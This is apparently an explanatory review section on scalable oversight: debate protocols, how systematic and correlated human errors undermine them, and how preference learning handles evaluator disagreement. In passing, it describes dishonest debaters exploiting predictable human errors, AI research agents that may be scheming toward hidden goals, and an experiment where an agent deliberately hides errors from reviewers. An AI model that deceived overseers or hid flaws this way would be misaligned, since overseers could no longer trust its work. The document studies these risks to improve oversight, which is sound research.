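Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let d be the number of rounds of splitting and ρ a measure of how fragile the argument is. An honest Alice who can answer all the subquestions correctly, and whose argument is stable enough, can expect at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

whatever Bob does. Against any Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

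$$\frac{P(\text{her answer is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. If η is small enough, Alice does best by answering correctly.

Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if she splits each claim into very few subclaims. The bound on his computation includes the factor $2^{3q}$ for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for the ten arguments of an essay. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof constructs him using a procedure that requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

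### When an argument is stable

An argument is stable if slightly unreliable subclaims make its conclusion only slightly unreliable. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then whichever way the errors coincide,

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

One of the paper's examples is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two thirds of them do. If there are 600 studies, 400 are favourable. A quarter of those, or 100, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

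A claim that needs all three of its subclaims has ρ = 3, because errors in the subclaims might never coincide, so each could spoil the conclusion separately. If all three subclaims are true but any two would be enough, ρ is 1.5. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to $\rho^d$, where d is the number of layers. Over three layers, this factor is 27 when every subclaim is needed, which is no better than picking leaves at random, and about 3 when two of three suffice. Redundancy therefore helps against dishonest debaters as well as random errors. However, it usually requires more subclaims, and the proof's bound on Bob's effort grows very quickly with their number.

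Stability isn't needed to keep false answers out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that when an argument is unstable, the method returns no answer. It becomes useless if this happens on most of the questions that matter. Mathematical proofs are an obvious difficulty, since a single wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. (The main theorem in their earlier preprint had an error, which they fixed in the current version by changing the definition of stability.)

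The first attempt to train language models this way didn't work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages, with stronger AI models judging the leaves. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. One of the larger provers wrote subclaims barely related to the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training, but models this small may be unable to split an argument sensibly. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they say their results don't refute the theory. UK AISI lists a trial with human participants among the experiments that still need doing.

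### Allowing for wrong answers in unknown places

Prover-estimator debate treats the person's answer to the leaf question as true. If that answer is predictably wrong, a dishonest debater can beat an honest one. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to make debate tolerate some of these errors.

Irving represents the person as an oracle H, a source of answers that the debate can consult but not look inside. H takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. (If developers know where people go wrong, they can deal with those questions separately.)

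Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and replace the person's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every choice of this set. One such choice is the set of questions that people actually get wrong. So if the assumption about H holds, an argument that survives Bob's best choice also survives people's real errors, wherever they are.

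Bob can't write out a list of all the questions he would overwrite, because it would be far too long. Irving borrows the saved copies from cross-examination:

1. After seeing the main question, Bob is copied. The copy is called Cliff.
2. For any leaf question, Cliff can say whether Bob may overwrite the answer. Cliff starts afresh each time, so he can't adapt to what happened before.
3. Sample questions from μ show whether Cliff flags more than the permitted fraction.
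4. Alice and Bob then debate, and Bob sets the answer to any leaf question that Cliff flags.

This makes Bob's choices consistent, but Cliff must work out in advance which answers will be worth overwriting, which could be very hard. Irving is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, since Bob can then choose only sets he can describe efficiently.

A more basic problem is whether μ should represent the questions people normally answer or the leaf questions that trained debaters produce. Irving warns that these can be extremely different. Suppose people are always wrong on a particular 2% of everyday questions, perhaps because a certain wording confuses them, and always right on the rest. If training leads debaters to draw 10% of their leaf questions from this 2%, the error rate at the leaves is 10%, and a tree that needs all 27 answers to be correct gives the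 right result only about 6% of the time. The 2% error rate was correct for everyday questions, but it doesn't apply to the questions debaters produce after training.

Developers could instead measure the error rate ε on the leaf questions that the trained debaters produce. But those questions may change again as training continues, and someone still has to know the right answers to count the errors.

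### Objections to the proposal

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai objected that many of the questions we would want people to answer have no source of truth against which to measure ε. Irving offered two partial answers. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can give better answers to compare against, though this also requires knowing μ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stop being useful for the work they want done, then lower it a little.

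Irving acknowledges that the second answer sets ε by what is practical for developers, not by how often people are wrong. If people err on 5% of questions and useful work requires ε below 2%, the guarantee doesn't apply. Comparison with an expert team is better evidence, but it will miss any errors that the experts share with everyone else.

Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's interference. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. In his example, the debate is about a single program, but μ covers all programs equally. Bob can therefore overwrite all the answers that matter to it, because they are a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers.

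The same thing can happen with ordinary questions. If μ covers a million equally likely questions and ε is 2%, Bob may overwrite 20,000 answers. That is enough to cover all 27 leaves of a tree, so redundancy in the tree doesn't help. An argument survives only if the questions supporting it are common enough in μ that Bob runs out of overwrites. Irving's reply didn't address this objection, which may be the more serious of the two. Measuring μ on the questions in actual debates would make each overwritten leaf use up more of Bob's 2%, but training can change which questions those are.

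Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued for a much more detailed theory of human error that would distinguish mostly random mistakes from those that manipulation pushes in a chosen direction. With a single ε, all errors count the same. Using a single ε helps if developers know nothing about the errors, because the guarantee then covers the worst case, but if they do know something, it gives Bob far more power than he needs and makes good arguments fail.

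### Errors that occur together

The AI systems that produce the work can share blind spots, as the evaluators did in the tree with half-shared errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, argues that this would be especially dangerous if AI agents did most of the research on whether their successors are safe. The agents may share weights, training data and a reward model, the people reviewing them may share biases, and the studies may share assumptions and methods.

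The paper's example is ten research papers, each with some evidence that the next AI agent isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, which has a 10% chance of being false. If the papers provide no evidence when the theory is false, the risk is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, though nobody has made a mistake in any individual paper.

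Reviewing each paper more carefully wouldn't reveal this. Comparing them in pairs might not either, because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do. The paper argues that existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to combine uncertain, correlated answers. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since Bob can state how the subclaims within one step depend on one another. But he gives separate estimates at each step, and a shared assumption may underlie branches that the debate never visits.

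Optimisation also affects which errors remain. Suppose agents make 1,000 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, leaving 50 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. Training the agents on the reviewers' verdicts shifts the balance further towards subtle errors. Reviewers may then find fewer mistakes and conclude that the work is improving. The paper adds that agents may make mistakes unlike any that people make, which reviewers have no practice in spotting.

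Experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who judge with AI help can also pick up shared errors from their assistant. Three people who consult the same assistant therefore count as fewer than three independent evaluators, even if they never speak to each other.

### What a designer has to measure

To predict how a hierarchy will perform, a designer needs to know how often evaluators are wrong on the same questions, as well as their average accuracy. If two evaluators each err on 2% of questions independently, both should be wrong on 0.04%. If half of their errors are shared, both will be wrong on about 1%. Testing them on 1,000 questions with known answers would most likely reveal no joint errors in the first case and about ten in the second. The test is cheap, and its result determines whether hiring more evaluators is worth the money.

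Designers have to measure the error rate on the leaf questions that the trained system produces, and they should measure it again as training changes those questions. They should also find out how much more often people err when someone is trying to mislead them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes an experiment in which one team instructs an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Comparing how often the second team misses deliberately hidden errors and ordinary ones would show how far an opponent can exploit people's weaknesses.

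For long arguments, designers need to know how confident people can justifiably be. It takes many questions to distinguish an evaluator who is right 99% of the time from one who is right 96% of the time, since on a hundred questions the first would make about one mistake and the second about four. UK AISI asks whether training signals improve if developers give less weight to judgements that evaluators are unsure of, and whether discussion or more time to reflect helps. Discussion can correct individual mistakes, but it can also turn independent errors into shared ones, so designers should measure joint errors before and after discussion.

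Stability also depends partly on people. UK AISI proposes making small changes to what participants in an oversight method see and measuring how much the result changes. If rewording one leaf question often reverses the final answer, the argument is too fragile for its evaluators, whatever its logical structure.

All of these measurements need questions with known answers. These can come from work that experts can judge but the evaluators in the test can't, or from finished research whose results the AI system hasn't seen. Neither source directly shows how people will do on questions that no expert can answer. On those questions, the data would not reveal errors that everyone shares, including experts.

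## Disagreement among human evaluators

Developers can judge most outputs only by evaluators' verdicts, which often conflict. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The evaluators' agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people therefore picked the same answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

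Standard preference learning treats these conflicts as random error around one shared opinion. But two people comparing essays about charging drivers can disagree for other reasons. One may know transport economics and notice a bad estimate that the other misses. One may take "better" to mean more persuasive, and the other more accurate. Or they may agree on both points and still differ over whether cleaner air justifies the cost to poorer drivers. Disagreement can come from random error, unequal expertise, an ambiguous question or different values, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

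### Asking the same person twice

Suppose evaluators choose output A over output B 60% of the time. They may all slightly prefer A but often choose B by mistake, or 60% of them may always choose A and 40% always choose B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same quality gap in both cases, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Asking more people once each would never show which case is true.

Asking each person twice would. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time at random picks A twice with probability 0.36 and B twice with probability 0.16, so they agree with themselves 52% of the time. People with fixed views agree with themselves 100% of the time. If ten people all repeat their first choice, the chance of that happening through noise alone is about one in 700. More generally, if p is a person's chance of choosing A,

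$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between people} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where Var(p) measures how much p varies from person to person. It is 0 when everyone is equally torn.

Real evaluators seem to fall between these extremes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate applied to our 60–40 comparison, the split could mean that 64% of people prefer A and everyone picks the output they like less about 15% of the time.

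The test can make people look more consistent than they are, because they may remember their first answer. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since someone who falls for a confident tone will probably fall for it again. High self-agreement rules out random error as the main cause of disagreement but leaves the other three causes possible.

### What repeated questions have revealed

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of scores that the same person gave to similar items in two public datasets. People score chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs.

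In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two items were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 32% as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. Someone scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

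Wording also affected the scores. When two PluriHarms requests meant the same thing, their scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the evaluators also rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings could partly be an artifact of the rating scale, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent people would produce a better reward model.

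De Langis and colleagues kept the text blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, so that they could record what each person read and for how long. Evaluators who disagreed had switched between the two answers more often and read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315), but they read almost the same share of the words. This suggests that hard choices cause more of the disagreement than careless reading does, although the differences are too small to show why evaluators disagreed on any single comparison.

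Agreement can also hide careless reading. The words participants skipped were mostly near the ends of answers, especially the answers they rejected. If all three evaluators stop reading early, they may miss the same flaw in the last paragraph and agree.

### Estimating error and expertise

When a question has a right answer, developers can estimate who is reliable without knowing the answers. Dawid and Skene showed how in 1979, and many later methods build on their model. It gives each evaluator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each verdict for each true level of quality. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use a version that works like this:

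1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use these guesses to estimate each evaluator's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how likely each output is to be good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 uses the formula

$$P(\text{quality} = c \mid \text{verdicts}) \propto \mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c, y_r]$$

where $\mu_c$ is how common quality c is, and $\pi_r[c, y_r]$ is the chance that evaluator r gives the verdict $y_r$ when the quality is c. Suppose half of all outputs are good. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time calls an output good, and two who are right 60% of the time call it bad. The product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for good and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for bad, so the output is good with probability 80%. A majority vote would have called it bad.

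Unlike a positive β, a confusion matrix can describe someone who is too strict or who reliably gives the wrong verdict. But the model assumes that each output has one true quality and that evaluators err independently given that quality. Under this assumption, two people with the same bias both look reliable because their verdicts agree.

Differences in values cause a worse failure. Suppose 60% of evaluators always favour cleaner air, 40% always favour cheaper driving, and every comparison is between the two. Starting from the majority verdicts, the model rates the larger group as always right and the smaller one as always wrong, so it assigns near certainty to the majority's answer despite the 60–40 split.

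Bonagiri and colleagues keep the probability instead of converting it into a verdict, so the output in the example earns 0.8 of a point. They report that their rankings of AI systems change less than majority-vote rankings do when some evaluators drop out. This stability helps anyone who has to repeat an evaluation, but a stable ranking can still be wrong if most evaluators share a bias.

For comparisons, the equivalent is a separate β for each evaluator. But an evaluator who judges less reliably can look the same as one who sees less difference between the outputs, so developers can compare two evaluators' β only if they assume both have the same values.

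Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, also let each evaluator's β vary with the question, because people are often expert in only part of a task. They trained simulated robots on feedback from four simulated evaluators with different specialities. Sending each comparison to the evaluator with the highest β, instead of a random evaluator, raised the average reward from 396 to 756 on a balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a walking task. The balancing results varied widely across only five runs. They gave the algorithm every β in advance, but no developer knows these values for real people.

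Some comparisons fell between the evaluators' specialities, so nobody judged them well. The same could happen in a two-level system. A transport economist can compare two drafts of the argument about trams, but comparing whole plans may require knowledge of economics, engineering and law. Splitting a task makes it easier to find an expert for each part, but there may be no expert who can judge the parts together.

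Developers can also weight verdicts by the evaluators' confidence, and UK AISI asks whether it would help to give less weight to people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. If errors are independent and stated confidence is accurate, the best weight for a verdict with confidence c is ln(c/(1 − c)). One person who is 90% sure then slightly outweighs five who are 60% sure. However, the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers became more confident in its mistakes after researching them, so weighting by confidence would have given those mistakes more influence.

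### When evaluators answer different questions

Reliability estimates don't help when the question is ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. An evaluator who always takes it to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean supportive will both pass every test of consistency.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Answering 1963 is therefore not a mistake that a better evaluator would correct.

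When ambiguity causes disagreement, a natural remedy is to settle the context before comparing outputs. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the judgement into choosing a context and then deciding which output is better in that context. An evaluator comparing a gentle and a blunt answer about a serious illness would first learn whether the reader is a frightened patient or a doctor. Giving all evaluators the same context also tests why they disagree. If the disagreement disappears, ambiguity caused it; otherwise, the evaluators differ in knowledge or values, or the context is still ambiguous.

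### What pooled comparisons add up to

Disagreements over values are harder to handle because there may be no error to correct. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. This includes an evaluator's values, mood and reading of the instructions.

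Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and must decide whether to mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it raises the average by 1.2 points, but 80% of evaluators choose the answer that leaves it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4 points, yet every evaluator would make the same choice as before. The researchers prove that even an unlimited number of comparisons with hidden context can't always reveal which output has the higher average value.

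A reward model trained on pooled comparisons learns something else, which they identify as the Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The reason is short. If evaluators compare all pairs equally often and training reaches its minimum, then for every output a

$$\sum_b P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \sum_b \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The left side is proportional to $a$'s Borda count. The right side increases with $a$'s score $r_a$, so outputs that win more often must score higher.

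The Borda count does no harm when hidden context adds the same kind of noise to every output, because it then ranks outputs by their average value. It can go wrong when some people care much more than others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three groups of equal size who value summaries of different lengths.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
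|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If everyone picks what they prefer, the medium summary beats each of the others in two thirds of comparisons. The reward model therefore ranks it first, although it has the lowest average.

Some people would defend that result because the medium summary gives every group something. A rule that helped the worst-off group as much as possible would also choose it, but comparisons can't support such a rule. Adding 100 to every score in one group can change which group is worst off without changing that group's choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. But these averages give more weight to a group that chooses carefully, because careful choices look the same in the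 data as strong feelings.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives evaluators see. In another of the paper's examples, the top-ranked response changes when a third response rises from 2% to 4% of the alternatives. The researchers then estimated people's values from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top choice on 136.

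Evaluators can exploit the rule too, as the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* points out. Someone who likes X best, Y almost as much and Z least could falsely report preferring Z to Y. This lowers Y's score and helps X win.

### Learning about values from the same people

Developers can estimate how much people's values vary by linking two judgements from the same person. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different questions that one person has answered, so that it predicts both answers together. They then use it to predict what would happen if the two questions were the same. This works like the repeat-question test, but nobody has to answer a question twice. The estimate corrects part of the error that comes from assuming everyone is alike.

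Rankings of three outputs could also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that three-way preferences are necessary. Suppose half the evaluators rank summaries long, medium, short and the other half rank them short, medium, long. Every comparison of two summaries splits 50–50, as it would if people chose at random. But the medium summary never comes first in a full ranking, whereas random rankings would put it first a third of the time.

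If developers know which group each evaluator belongs to, they can learn the average exactly. One method sends each comparison to a panel with one person from each group and keeps only unanimous verdicts. For long against medium summaries, the gaps in the table are 3, −1 and −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1,

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose long})}{P(\text{all choose medium})} = e^{3} \times e^{-1} \times e^{-1} = e^{1} \approx 2.7$$

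The exponents add up, so unanimous panels favour the summary with the higher average value, but only about 9% of panels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, a method that trains the policy directly from these verdicts can reliably find the average only if it ignores every comparison on which the panel disagrees.

The method also relies on evaluators' mistakes. Two of the three groups prefer the medium summary, so a panel chooses the long one unanimously only when members of both groups err. If evaluators never erred, no panel here would be unanimous. People with weak preferences make more mistakes, so the strength of their preferences can be inferred from the data.

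In a test with simulated groups, training on unanimous verdicts raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers resampled each panel until it agreed, so the test doesn't account for the data lost when split panels are discarded. A more practical option is to train a separate reward model for each group and average the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

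*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective instead of averaging them. It looks for policies that can't be made better for one group without becoming worse for another. All three summary lengths in the table meet this condition, so somebody still has to choose among them.

### Predicting how people would split

Developers can also train a model to predict the spread of judgements. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score for each output with a distribution of scores, for example one with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that A beats B is then

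$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread warns that evaluators' choices depend on something the model can't see.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some evaluators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When the researchers combined the two without saying which was which, the outputs explained only 53%, so the method had detected the missing information.

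The spread also helped with safety. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. With one version of the new method, scoring each response by the lowest 1% of its predicted distribution cut this to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Evaluators' verdicts can vary widely because an output is divisive or because it is confusing. A developer can't tell these causes apart without knowing which verdicts came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that most practical estimation methods can't reliably recover from anonymous comparisons how much people's values vary.

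Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train AI evaluators to state what share of people would prefer output B. For each comparison, the model states a probability p and earns the reward

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where y is 1 if the recorded choice was B and 0 if it was A. If 60% of people prefer B, answering 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while answering 1 earns only 0.60. The model therefore does best by reporting the true split, even though it sees one verdict at a time.

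For the same total of 50,000 verdicts, 50,000 comparisons with one verdict each produced better predictions than 5,000 comparisons with ten each. On Gemma 2 9B, the mean squared error fell to 0.076, from 0.107 with the best prompting method. The typical error was still about 28 percentage points, though some of that is noise in the target, because the researchers estimated the target from ten verdicts.

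Those verdicts came from Gemini playing various personas, not from people. In a separate test on comparisons that three people had judged, the trained Gemma model matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This shows that the training carried over to human majorities, but not that the model can predict how people's judgments will split.

Single verdicts on many comparisons are a good way to measure the size of a split, but they don't reveal its cause. A developer could spend most of the budget on single verdicts and reserve a small part for repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small repeated subset would be informative.

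### Statistical hierarchies of evaluators

Most evaluators judge too few outputs for developers to estimate their β or their values separately. A statistical hierarchy addresses this by assuming that each person's parameters come from a distribution that describes their group. The groups' parameters can in turn come from a distribution for the whole population. (This is a hierarchy of assumptions about people. It doesn't split the task or the system.)

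Suppose evaluators in a group are right 75% of the time on average, and they vary by an amount that makes the group average worth 20 judgements of evidence. After someone gets k of n test questions right, the estimate of their accuracy is

$$\frac{k + 20 \times 0.75}{n + 20}$$

A newcomer who gets 4 out of 4 right has an estimated accuracy of 79%, not 100%, while someone who gets 40 out of 40 right has one of 92%. The estimate depends less on the group as a person makes more judgments.

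Partial pooling is the statistical term for estimating each evaluator's judgements from both their own data and the group's. A standard reward model pools completely, treating all evaluators as one person, while a separate model for each evaluator doesn't pool at all. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2018 comparison in which partial pooling gave the best balance between describing individuals and predicting new judgements. The same approach works for values. The estimate of a person's preference for gentle over blunt answers can start at the group's average and change as they make more choices.

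Grouping evaluators by how they answer may work better than grouping them by personal traits. Xu and Jurgens report that gender, race, age and politics affect judgements of toxic language, but that demographic traits don't consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks. Moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geography or culture did. When Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a hierarchical statistical model to evaluators' inconsistency, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it.

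Partial pooling works less well for evaluators with rare but firm views. Their disagreements with the group look at first like mistakes, and the estimates will reflect their views only after many judgements. Developers who collect ten judgements per person will seldom have enough.

### Resolving disagreement or preserving it

UK AISI's research agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle know, even if nobody knows it yet. If so, when evaluators disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and developers should try to find out who. The assumption clearly holds for questions such as whether a program runs or whether a summary matches its source.

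There are also practical reasons to settle on one answer when people's values differ. Shirali and colleagues note that a system often can't tell what kind of user it is serving, and that a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The argument for preserving disagreement is that a single verdict permanently discards information. Xu and Jurgens point out that majority voting can silence minorities, as well as experts when non-experts outnumber them. Chua and colleagues add that forcing evaluators to choose one answer can create a winner where they would have accepted several. Their study involved 20 Malaysians and 107 prompts on locally contested topics. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three AI responses as acceptable or not. On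 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response.

That figure alone doesn't show that different communities each have their own coherent answer. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved response. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that communities differ in this way. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a comparison between two of them can't record.

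Ghafouri and colleagues object to both resolving disagreement and preserving it, because both approaches assume that verdicts express opinions, and some don't. Someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 has no minority view to protect. Their critics reply that richer models of noise could account for such cases. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a missing opinion, an ambiguous question and a difference in values call for different treatment, and a noise parameter doesn't distinguish between them.

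It seems better to preserve disagreement in the data and decide separately how the system should handle it. Recording who gave each verdict doesn't commit developers to any particular method, but discarding that information rules out most of the methods above. The policy still has to produce a response, so someone must choose whose preferences it follows, which Shirali and colleagues say is a social question as well as a technical one.

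### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Splitting a task can cause another problem even when every evaluator reasons consistently. Suppose an output is acceptable only if its evidence and reasoning are both sound, and three evaluators judge it as follows.

| Evaluator | Evidence sound? | Reasoning sound? | Accept the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
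| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Developers who combine majority votes on each part of an output may accept it even when a majority of evaluators would reject it as a whole. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proves that the problem extends beyond this example. Roughly, no procedure can always give consistent group judgements if it allows any consistent individual judgements, treats all evaluators equally, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question. List and Pettit (2004) compare this with the older paradox in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Developers can avoid the problem by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. For example, they can have evaluators vote only on the parts and let logic determine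 the whole, or vote only on the whole and ignore the parts.

Which is more accurate depends on the mistake developers most want to avoid. If each evaluator is right about each part 80% of the time and all errors are independent, three evaluators would accept outputs at these rates:

| True state of the output | Votes on the parts accept | Vote on the whole accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts sound | 80% | 70% |
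| One part flawed | 9% | 7% |
| Both parts flawed | 1% | 0.5% |

When evaluators vote on each part of an output, they accept more of the good outputs than when they vote on the whole, but also slightly more of the bad ones. The advantage on good outputs grows with the number of parts. If an essay has ten sound arguments and evaluators are right about each one 90% of the time, they accept the essay 75% of the time by voting on each argument and 28% of the time by voting on the whole essay.

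These figures are based on treating disagreement as random error. Suppose instead that Ben is the only expert on reasoning and Chloe the only expert on evidence. Each has then found a real flaw, but two non-experts have outvoted the expert on each part. Weighting verdicts by expertise on each part would lead to the output being rejected, as would a stricter rule like Ought's, which gave sceptics more weight.

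If the evaluators differ in their values, voting on the parts can approve something almost nobody wants. For example, if ten evaluators read the essay with ten arguments and each finds a different argument unacceptable, every argument has 90% support, but all ten people would reject the essay. Training on votes about the parts doesn't penalize the policy for producing such an essay, as long as a majority accepts each argument.

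This is easy to miss in a hierarchy. Developers usually send different parts to different people, so nobody judges enough of the output to have a view of the whole, and there is nothing to put in the last column of a table like Ana, Ben and Chloe's. To find out how often the two methods give different results, developers would have to give every part of some outputs to the same few evaluators and work out what each of them would have decided alone.
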